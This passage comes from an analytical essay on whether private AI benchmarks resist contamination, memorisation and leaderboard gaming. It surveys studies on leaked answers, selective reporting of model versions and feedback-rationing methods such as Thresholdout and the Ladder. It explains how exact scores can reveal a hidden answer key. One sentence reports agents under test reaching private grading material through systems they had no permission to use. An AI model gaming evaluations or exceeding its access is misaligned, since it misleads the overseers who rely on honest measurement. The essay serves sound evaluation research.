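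The effect on a score can be large. Suppose 45 of the company's 150 tasks are broken, the rate OpenAI estimated for the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. If the grader rejected every solution to the broken tasks, the model solved 93 of the 105 sound ones, or 89%. If the grader accepted every solution to them, the model solved only 48 sound ones, or 46%. Both extremes are unlikely, but someone would have to read the tasks to learn which is closer to the truth.

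Publishing tasks does not ensure that anyone acts on the mistakes in them. Leech and colleagues complain that researchers go on using benchmarks long after their flaws are well known. A keeper can also pay experts to review private tasks, and a careful review may find more mistakes than publication does if nobody checks the published tasks. But critics of a public benchmark can audit it without the keeper's permission and publish what they find.

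### Whether the test measures the ability

A benchmark with no faulty questions can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Without it, even an accurate score of 93 out of 150 would do little to support the claim that the model can do research engineering. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning.

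Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and selected 445 that each introduced a benchmark, filtering by keyword, then with an AI model, then by hand. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

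| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when the makers gave a definition, it was contested 47.8% of the time. These percentages are approximate because many of the judgements were difficult. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

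These figures suggest that publication does not guarantee quality. The makers had all described their benchmarks in papers at leading conferences, yet nearly half gave no evidence that their test measured what they said it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance.

The review also shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a benchmark without seeing its tasks. The experts worked from papers, which mostly describe a benchmark's design. The company could answer nearly all of the same questions about its private test. It could define research engineering, explain how it chose the 150 tasks, compare them with its engineers' real projects, and give a margin of error.

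Outsiders would still need to read some of the tasks to see whether they fit that description. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. A keeper could accurately describe such a test as "competition mathematics", and a reader with only that description would be unlikely to notice the problem.

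## Contamination and whether secrecy is the only defence

Supporters of private benchmarks claim that contamination soon stops a published test from measuring ability, and that secrecy is the only way to prevent this. Good evidence supports the first claim, but the second is too strong, because a test only has to stay secret until the models have taken it. When tasks are expensive to write, though, the benchmark's maintainers have good reason to reuse them, which can mean keeping them secret for years.

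### How models come to see test tasks

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining, so benchmark tasks posted online can easily end up in the training data. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested OpenAI's GPT models on programming and mathematics problems from two puzzle websites. The models' success depended on when a problem came out and how popular it was on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which suggests that they remembered some answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the contaminated share of six multiple-choice tests ranged from 1% to 47%. Contamination raised accuracy significantly on two tests but had little effect on a third, MMLU, so finding a task in the training data does not prove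 that it inflated the score.

A model can also learn the answers from the material a test is based on. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private medical test built from published case reports. A model trained on the reports can recall the diagnosis without having seen the question. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because its problems come from open-source projects whose fixes are public. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which answers reach a model, and conclude that keeping a test private closes only one, in which the test items themselves get into the training data.

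After pretraining, developers train their models further on narrower material, which often includes exercises similar to popular tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as malpractice. It distorts comparisons in much the same way as contamination, because a model with more practice can outscore a better one. It isn't contamination in the strict sense, since the model never sees the test itself. Secrecy offers little protection if developers know what kind of task to expect, as a company does when it writes its own private test.

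An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran a web-searching agent on six medical tests. On MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time, however hard the question. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another test.

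Agents can sometimes find the answer without using the web, because some programming tests have left the later fix in the project's version history. Angulo and colleagues report that blocking access to those later changes lowers scores.

### How much a score rises

Suppose that a model would solve a share p of a benchmark's tasks if it had seen none of them. It has in fact seen a share c, and it solves a share q of those. If the tasks it has seen are no easier than the rest, its measured score is:

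(1 − c)p + cq = p + c(q − p)

With p = 50%, c = 20% and q = 90%, the unseen tasks contribute 40 points and the seen ones 18, so the measured score is 58%, which is eight points too high. The size of the error depends on how good the model already was, as the table shows for the same values of c and q.

| True ability (p) | Measured score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| 50% | 58% | 8 points |
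| 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| 85% | 86% | 1 point |

Weaker models gain the most from contamination, so equal contamination makes models look more alike than they are. Unequal contamination can also rank them in the wrong order. The contaminated model with a true ability of 50% scores 58%, ahead of an uncontaminated model with a true ability of 55%.

The effect of leaked answers can be estimated from a model's overall score, the share of questions whose answers leaked, and its score on those questions. Wang and colleagues give figures that allow a rough estimate. Their agent scored 87% on MedMCQA, found answers to about 24% of the questions, and got at least 95% of those right. It must therefore have scored about 84% or 85% on the rest, so the leaks added two or three points. The largest effect that Wang and colleagues calculated was 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last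 Exam. Both calculations assume that questions with leaked answers are otherwise as hard as the others. Even a few points can matter, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it.

The formula does not describe how q depends on the amount of exposure. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, then gave them the same test. The contaminated models had seen every task, so c was 100%. Models this small solve almost no such problems without having seen them, so p was close to zero and the score was almost entirely q.

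Up to ten copies barely changed scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. With the same number of copies, larger models improved more at predicting the reference solutions. Even a single copy noticeably improved those predictions without raising scores, so a model can be lightly contaminated and still score normally.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. The models also recalled solutions less reliably when the solutions were long or when the researchers made the models' word choice more random. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect of the contamination.

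The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is tiny by current standards, so the threshold of about 100 copies may not hold for leading models. A leading model can also combine a partly memorised detail with real skill, as GPT-5.2 did with the "edit_only" setting, while a model that can't solve any of the problems can only repeat what it has memorised.

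### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The three leading models that OpenAI tested in its February 2026 audit had memorized some tasks in great detail. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, produced details of the fix down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had 15 turns to question a model about each task, while another model judged how much each answer revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, OpenAI used a further model to check the clearest cases for leaks.

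The audit shows that leakage happened, but not how much it raised any model's score. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorised, and a model that can reproduce a fix under persistent prompting may not use it in an ordinary test. The company did report that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it.

OpenAI also examined whether the tasks were fair. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for models, the 59.4% does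 not apply to the whole benchmark. The reviewers found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

Leakage raises scores more when tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name missing from the description, a model will almost always fail unless it has memorised the original repair. In the formula, q − p is therefore largest on the faulty tasks. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems without memorisation, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so much of any further progress would probably have come from memorisation.

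### Why rerunning the test does not help

Suppose ten laboratories rerun the model with a true ability of 50% on the same tasks, and all get about 58%. The result is reproducible but about eight points too high. Every laboratory tests a model that has memorised the same material, so more reruns only make people more confident in the wrong number. This is the best argument for private benchmarks, because it shows that a completely open test can still mislead everyone who checks it.

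Critics can reply that openness helps people find mistakes in the evaluation code as well as in the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program was rejecting about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions, and they could help fix it because the code was public.

Contamination is hard to find by inspecting a benchmark's tasks, because much of the evidence is in the training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at 30 models and found that the developers of only nine reported how far their training data overlapped with the tests. Developers had released the training data for four of the nine and published overlap statistics for the other five. For most of the remaining models, a reader could study every task in a public benchmark and still not know how contaminated the results were.

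A replication with new tasks would expose the problem, since the model would score about 50% on unseen tasks of similar difficulty. Contamination is therefore a reason to put less weight on reproduction and more on replication, and to use tasks the model has not seen before the test. It is not a reason to hide the tasks afterwards, unless the keeper wants to test another model with them.

### Hidden rules and gaming

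Economists and computer scientists have studied a more general reason for secrecy, which applies even if models memorise nothing. People who know exactly how they will be scored may work on raising the score instead of improving the quality it is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats this as a game in which one side announces a rule, such as a formula for credit scores, and the other side spends money or effort to look better under it. Lenders and others often cite such gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. The paper instead designs public rules that account for gaming in advance, which requires an estimate of how much money or effort people would need to change what the rule measures.

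Braverman and Garg show in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) that a partly random rule can do better than a fixed one. Randomness normally adds mistakes, but people may not find a small change worth the effort if it only improves their chance of passing. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best random rule beats the best fixed one, but notes that regulations may limit random rules in some fields.

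Ederer, Holden and Meyer reached a related result in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the worker can concentrate on whichever pays better for the effort. A worker who doesn't know the weights divides effort more evenly but bears more risk.

These are mathematical results about applicants and workers, so they apply to AI benchmarks only by analogy. They also support unpredictability more than secrecy, since Braverman and Garg's rule is public and only its outcome is uncertain. A benchmark's keeper could follow the same principle by publishing 5,000 tasks and drawing 150 at random on the day of the test. A company would then have to prepare for all 5,000, which might be close to learning the skill itself. This would work best when tasks are cheap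 to produce in large numbers and models can't memorise the whole pool.

### Marker strings and filtered training data

The easiest alternative to secrecy is for developers to leave published tasks out of their training data. A benchmark's makers can help by putting a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for, in every file. A model that repeats the string has almost certainly trained on one of the files. But as *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, the method depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop one who wants to cheat. It also fails if someone copies a question onto a forum without the string. OpenAI recommends that developers strictly respect canary strings and that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords.

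Developers can also search their training data for the tasks themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is manageable for a few thousand training tasks, but much harder for the trillions of words in a pretraining collection.

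Filters that match short phrases miss reworded test questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on such questions reached the level of GPT-4, a much stronger model. Filters also leave the source material in place. To remove every trace of SWE-bench Verified, a developer would have to discard the public history of the projects behind it, which is useful training data.

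Developers can filter a benchmark out of their training data only if they can read the test. Readers also have to take the developer's word for the result of the filtering unless the training data is public. Filtering and marker strings are worth using because they take so little effort, but a company that wanted a high score could ignore them.

### Altered tasks and new ones

Test makers can also change the questions so that a memorised answer no longer fits. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording the problems removed the whole advantage. The results were much less encouraging in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 ways of altering questions, including synonyms, translation, extra wrong options and new questions based on the old ones. The researchers trained ten models on five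 benchmarks, lightly in one version and heavily in another, and compared the results question by question.

A successful alteration had to meet two conditions. First, an uncontaminated model should pass and fail the same questions as before, since otherwise the new test measures something else. Second, training on the original questions should not change a model's results on the altered ones. No method was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks, and none did well on both conditions.

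Model size may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues used models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, which may be able to match a reworded question to one they were trained on, while Schaeffer's tiny models could only reproduce memorised text. If so, rewording will probably be even less effective on today's leading models. New follow-up questions may work better. *JudgeAgent* (2025) reports that models deliberately trained on a test gained markedly less on newly generated extensions of its questions than on the originals.

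Generating whole tasks automatically creates other problems. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tests whether agents improve with practice, so each of its 24 groups contains five practice tasks and five test tasks. It reports recurring failures in generating these groups. If a practice task showed the agent the whole procedure for a test task, any improvement might only reflect reuse of a template. If the two tasks had nothing in common, a lack of improvement was uninformative too. In response, the developers separated the design, construction, calibration and final review of the tasks, which made the process less automatic.

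*AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended, to avoid answers the model may have seen in training. This works for factual questions, such as who holds an office, but a recent fact alone is not enough to build a research task.

People can also write new tasks, which is the most reliable alternative and one of the most expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 expert-written science questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each, and that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam set aside $500,000 for questions. New tasks also make it harder to measure progress. If this year's model scores lower than last year's, that may be because the tasks were harder. Researchers can check this by testing last year's model on the new tasks, but only if the developer still offers that model.

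*Benchmarking is Broken* favours releasing tests once they are retired and proposes replacing a fixed share of the tasks in every round. Evaluators could then use the tasks shared between rounds to put the scores on one scale.

### The same practice for every model

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, accepts that developers will prepare for tests and proposes to equalise that preparation. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) described him as considering benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

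Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) offers historical evidence against the need for secrecy. Statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and Hardt writes that this worked surprisingly well. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Scores on ImageNet did not carry over to other collections, but the best models on ImageNet also tended to be the best on the others, so public tests gave a reliable ranking for years.

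Language models changed this because their developers train them on different and often secret material. A worse model that scores higher "may have simply crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it. The remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models with and without training before the test. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Training the models first raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

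The method requires a separate set of practice tasks, and Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 such tasks. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters. Testers must also be able to train the model, so outsiders can use the method on a closed model only if its developer lets them train it.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on which practice set they used. Their own method of practice needs only one worked example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Before this practice, specially trained mathematics models beat the basic model they came from by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although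 one trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead.

A test given after equal practice measures how good a model can become at a task. Customers usually want to know how good the model is as sold, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping ordinary tests for that purpose. Equal practice corrects for differences in earlier practice, but it may not correct for memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate practice problems made them worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Much larger models may not forget as readily.

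### Competitions and sealed exams

Competitions make sure the problem is new to everyone. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* defines them as contests in which independent teams work on the same problem during a limited period. It recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it over the internet to a model. Under that rule, each task gives a fair result only once, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. Nearly all the paper's authors work for Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

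*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* acknowledges that competitions often go wrong, and says that every competition has "more ways to go wrong than to go right". In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could read the answers from the timestamps. In an earthquake prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that had already described the test data. Competitors have found many of these leaks because they examine the material so closely, and a private benchmark does not get that scrutiny.

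The "LLM Olympiad", the sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose, goes further than most competitions by keeping even the types of task secret, though the organisers would announce the rules, budgets and scoring methods in advance. A company could not spend months preparing for extraction problems, for example, because it would not know whether the exam included any. People who contributed tasks could not enter models in the same round, unless strict rules kept the two roles apart. If the organisers found a scoring error, they would disclose it, correct it and rerun every entry.

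Publishing the tasks afterwards would let outsiders correct errors that the organisers missed. Cruz and Aji give an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Two models made the same number of errors on the original version, but one made eight times as many as the other after researchers cleaned up the questions.

The sealed exam is the clearest counterexample to the claim that permanent secrecy is the only defence. However, if a model is closed, the organisers have to trust the developer to keep the version it entered. Once the tasks are published, they are also of little use for testing later models. Cruz and Aji call good tasks "the scarce resource" in their plan, and suggest prizes and public credit for the people who write them.

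### Tasks that take experts days to build

That scarcity is worse for research tasks. Suppose each of the company's 150 research-engineering tasks takes an expert five days to write and check. The whole set would then take 750 working days, or about three years of one person's time. At $1,000 a day, each task would cost $5,000, nearly 20 times as much as a GPQA question, and the whole set would cost $750,000.

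Several of the alternatives are impractical because tasks take experts so long to write. Writing 1,000 practice tasks to give every model would take experts about 20 years. Wang and Heckel's version needs only one example, but it relies on the most common answer, which is hard to identify when each answer is the code and report from a week-long project. Altering a task takes less work than writing a new one, but if the keeper changes only the dataset, a model that has memorised how to fix the original experiment can probably fix the new one too. Marker strings and filters are still worth using, though many research tasks come from papers and code that developers want in their training data.

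A sealed exam would work, but $750,000 is a lot to spend on tasks that would be used only once. A smaller exam would be cheaper but less precise. With 150 tasks, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and with 30 tasks the margin is about 17 points, too wide to separate most leading models.

Gradual replacement is a better compromise. If the keeper retired and published 50 randomly chosen tasks a year, replacing them would cost $250,000 a year and the test would keep its precision. Outsiders could read a third of the tasks every year. Because the choice was random, the faults they found would give a fair estimate of the faults in the rest. A task would stay secret for about three years on average, provided it did not leak when the keeper tested closed models.

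The keeper could save some of the experts' time by using problems from current research. An unpublished project is new to every model as long as no developer trains on its files, and the researchers have already done part of the setup. Competitions could similarly get tasks from organisations that want a real problem solved.

The keeper of expensive research tasks therefore has good reason to withhold them for several years, but not indefinitely. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. If a private benchmark becomes too easy just as quickly, its keeper can then publish all of the tasks and lose very little.

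## What secrecy fails to prevent

A developer can learn about a private benchmark's hidden tasks when its model takes the test, or from the scores alone, although supporters of private benchmarks usually assume that a test stays uncontaminated as long as nobody publishes its tasks. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from running the test many times and reporting only the best result, or the benchmark's keeper from earning money from the companies it grades. It makes both of these problems harder for outsiders to notice.

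### Sending the questions to the developer

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of research on closed models, points out that researchers who send test tasks to a developer's computers may contaminate a model that was clean when its training ended. It also found that researchers had leaked test data when they could have avoided it.

The developer receives the questions but usually not the answer key. Withholding the key does little to protect a multiple-choice exam, because an expert can work out the answers. It does more to protect research-engineering tasks, since working out a good solution might take days. But the developer's logs would also contain everything its model tried and every error message that came back. A developer with 150 such logs would know what kind of work the test requires and where its model goes wrong, and could write similar practice tasks without copying any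 of the originals.

The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of grid puzzles that each follow a different rule, have designed their tests around this problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The organisers have run commercial models on one set, which they call "semi-private", and they accept that it carries some risk of leakage. They keep the other fully private for final competition scores. Sending that set to a commercial model would end its privacy, so they cannot use it to grade one through the developer's interface.

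Developers can collect many of the prompts that visitors write on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that a developer that hosts its own model for the site receives every prompt visitors send to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data. When Singh and colleagues entered three models instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

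*The Leaderboard Illusion* compares a model trained without any Arena data with one trained on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of those on Arena's site, the win rate was 23.5% for the first model and 49.9% for the second. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show that scores from human visitors would rise as much. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a developer can gain a lot from seeing the right kind of question, even without an answer key.

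A company that writes its own 150 tasks avoids leaking them to another developer as long as it tests only its own models. To show that its model's score of 62% beats the score of a competitor's closed model, it has to send the tasks to the competitor and rely on the competitor's promise not to keep them. Agents under test have also obtained private grading material by entering systems they had no permission to use.

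### What scores give away

A developer can work out the answers to some hidden tests without seeing the questions. Suppose a test has 150 yes-or-no questions and its keeper returns an exact score for every submission. The developer submits random answers, then changes the first one and submits again. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can recover the whole answer key in about 150 submissions.

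*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a developer submits many random sets of answers, discards those that score below half, and lets the remaining sets vote on each question. Each remaining set is only slightly better than chance, but combining them raises the score further. By a rough calculation, 150 random sets would be enough to score about 70% on the 150 questions. The developer would still get only 50% on new questions, the same as guessing.

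Nobody could use this trick on research-engineering tasks, because each entry is a model that has to produce working code. But developers can still keep only the changes that raise a model's score, which gradually fits the model to those particular tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes this risk in the first version of the puzzles. The organisers used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and gave participants about 10,000 scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which considers how to run competitions in another field, cites the case as an example of a "slow information leak". This evidence does not establish how much the 10,000 scores inflated anyone's results.

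The danger is greater when the benchmark's keeper also develops the model being tested. The company in the example could run its 150 tasks every night while it trained the model. Outsiders would not know whether the 62% score came from the first run or the thousandth.

### Rationing the feedback

The usual margin of error on a score assumes that the developer finished the model before learning anything about the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, work out what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose first that it holds, and that the n tasks are a random sample from a larger pool. The chance that the score misses the model's true success rate by at least τ is then no more than

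2 exp(−2τ²n)

If a developer has seen no earlier scores, the chance that a score on 150 randomly drawn hidden tasks differs from the model's true success rate by 15 points or more is at most about 0.2%. If the developer has seen one earlier score and adjusted the model in response, this limit becomes 151 times as large, or about 35%, because the earlier score could have taken 151 values and each might have led to a different model. After two earlier scores, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and an honest developer will usually distort the scores far less, but a small hidden test guarantees little protection once its keeper starts reporting scores.

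The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is to give developers less feedback. Their method, called Thresholdout, needs a public set of examples and a hidden one:

1. The developer submits a model, and the keeper scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, the keeper returns only the public score. The developer learns that the model has not overfitted, meaning that it has not adapted to quirks of the public examples, and learns almost nothing else.
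3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the keeper returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the keeper stops answering.

The keeper also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't find it by trial and error.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 examples with random labels, which no program could truly predict with better than 50% accuracy. They put half of the examples in the hidden set, then chose 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both halves. When they reused the hidden set in the ordinary way, the resulting program appeared to be more than 63% accurate, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

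In theory, a keeper using this method can answer an enormous number of queries if few of them draw on the budget, but the hidden set must be very large. Under the constants in the proof, a keeper who wants to give ten answers that are all within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, needs about a million hidden tasks, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings, but it used 10,000 hidden examples, far more than any keeper is likely to have for research engineering.

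Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler because a leaderboard only has to get each developer's best score right. The keeper reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so developers learn nothing from small chance improvements. With k entries and n tasks, an attacker can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 10 entries to 1,000 therefore multiplies the error an attacker can cause on an ordinary leaderboard by 10, but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.4.

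Developers can weaken the Ladder by submitting from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed to keep the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A benchmark keeper who uses the Ladder for AI models would have to treat all versions from one company as one account's submissions.

Real competitors may do much less harm than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries that 200 teams had submitted to a contest on judging the quality of photographs, held on the competition site Kaggle. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best already behave as the Ladder would make them. This is good evidence that repeated use does not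 always spoil a test. However, Kaggle used 3,600 hidden examples for the live scores, 24 times as many as the company has tasks.

### The best of 27 attempts

A score can be too high even if the developer learns nothing from earlier scores. Suppose a company has several versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests them all on 150 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about four percentage points. Some versions will score above 50% by luck, and the more versions the company tests, the higher the best score is likely to be.

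| Equally good versions tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 27 | 58% |
| 50 | 59% |

If the company in the example tested 27 such versions and announced only the best, its 62% would correspond to a true rate of about 54%. This could happen even if the company never cheated or looked at the tasks. Trying 27 scaffolds with one model inflates the score in the same way.

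The table assumes that luck affects every task equally. In practice, versions of one model tend to pass and fail many of the same tasks, so their scores vary less by chance. If every version always passes a quarter of the tasks, always fails another quarter, and has an even chance on the rest, the best of 27 scores will be about six points too high instead of eight.

Singh and colleagues found companies choosing among private versions in this way on Chatbot Arena. They sampled votes on the site from January to March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. The site published scores only for models that became publicly available, so a developer could release its favourite and leave the other results unpublished. According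 to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 versions made one of them public, and it ranked second.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, they entered two versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good on internal measures, and these scored 1059 and 1097. As the researchers acknowledge in the paper, several of them work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

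Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but a developer who may discard the lower score benefits from this error. Arena's stronger objection concerns the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena points out that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. On the site's scale, a model 11 points ahead of another should win about 52% of their contests, and one 100 points ahead should win 64%.

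Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. If the 27 versions really differ, choosing the best one gives users a better model, and Arena reasonably considers that part of a benchmark's purpose. Only the part of the gain due to luck is an error. The scores of the two identical copies had margins of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. That is more than Arena's estimate, probably because each copy had received fewer votes, but well below 100 points.

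Arena also argues that the error shrinks over time, because visitors keep voting after a model's release and the new votes weren't used to select it. This is a good defence of Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't apply to a fixed private benchmark. If luck inflated a model's score on 150 tasks, the score stays inflated unless the benchmark's keeper retests the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

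### Whether private benchmarks last longer

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks and did not find that private ones saturated more slowly than public ones. Slower saturation might be expected if secrecy prevented developers from fitting their models to a test.

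The study measured saturation by comparing the best model's score with the fifth best. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap could be due to chance, and close to 0 when the models clearly differ. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gave an index of 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, with a gap of 11.4 points, had an index of 0.22. Nearly half of the benchmarks (29) had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

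Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark maintainers should not rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks saturated half as often as the whole sample, at 24% instead of 48%, a group of four would still contain at least two saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. So the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy.

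The result is also limited because the study included only benchmarks with public documentation and up-to-date leaderboards, so it could not cover tests that companies keep to themselves. It recorded each benchmark's scores at a single point in time and did not track how quickly the leading models converged. Older benchmarks were saturated more often (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but this trend was not statistically significant.

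Saturation is also different from contamination. Models may reach the top of a private benchmark because they can do the tasks it tests, in which case the benchmark worked as intended. The index can also be high when models still have much room to improve. The best models on LiveBench scored about 79%, but their scores were so close together that the index was 0.99, even though the benchmark regularly replaces its questions. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that secrecy makes a benchmark useful for longer, but little evidence about whether secrecy prevents contamination from inflating scores.

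If private tests lose their usefulness as fast as public ones, one reason may be that developers train their models on similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues say the ARC-AGI organisers used private tasks for official scores partly to stop developers from training to the test. They now argue that the performance of leading models depends on how well their training covers the kind of task being tested, and that this has led to "new forms of benchmark contamination".

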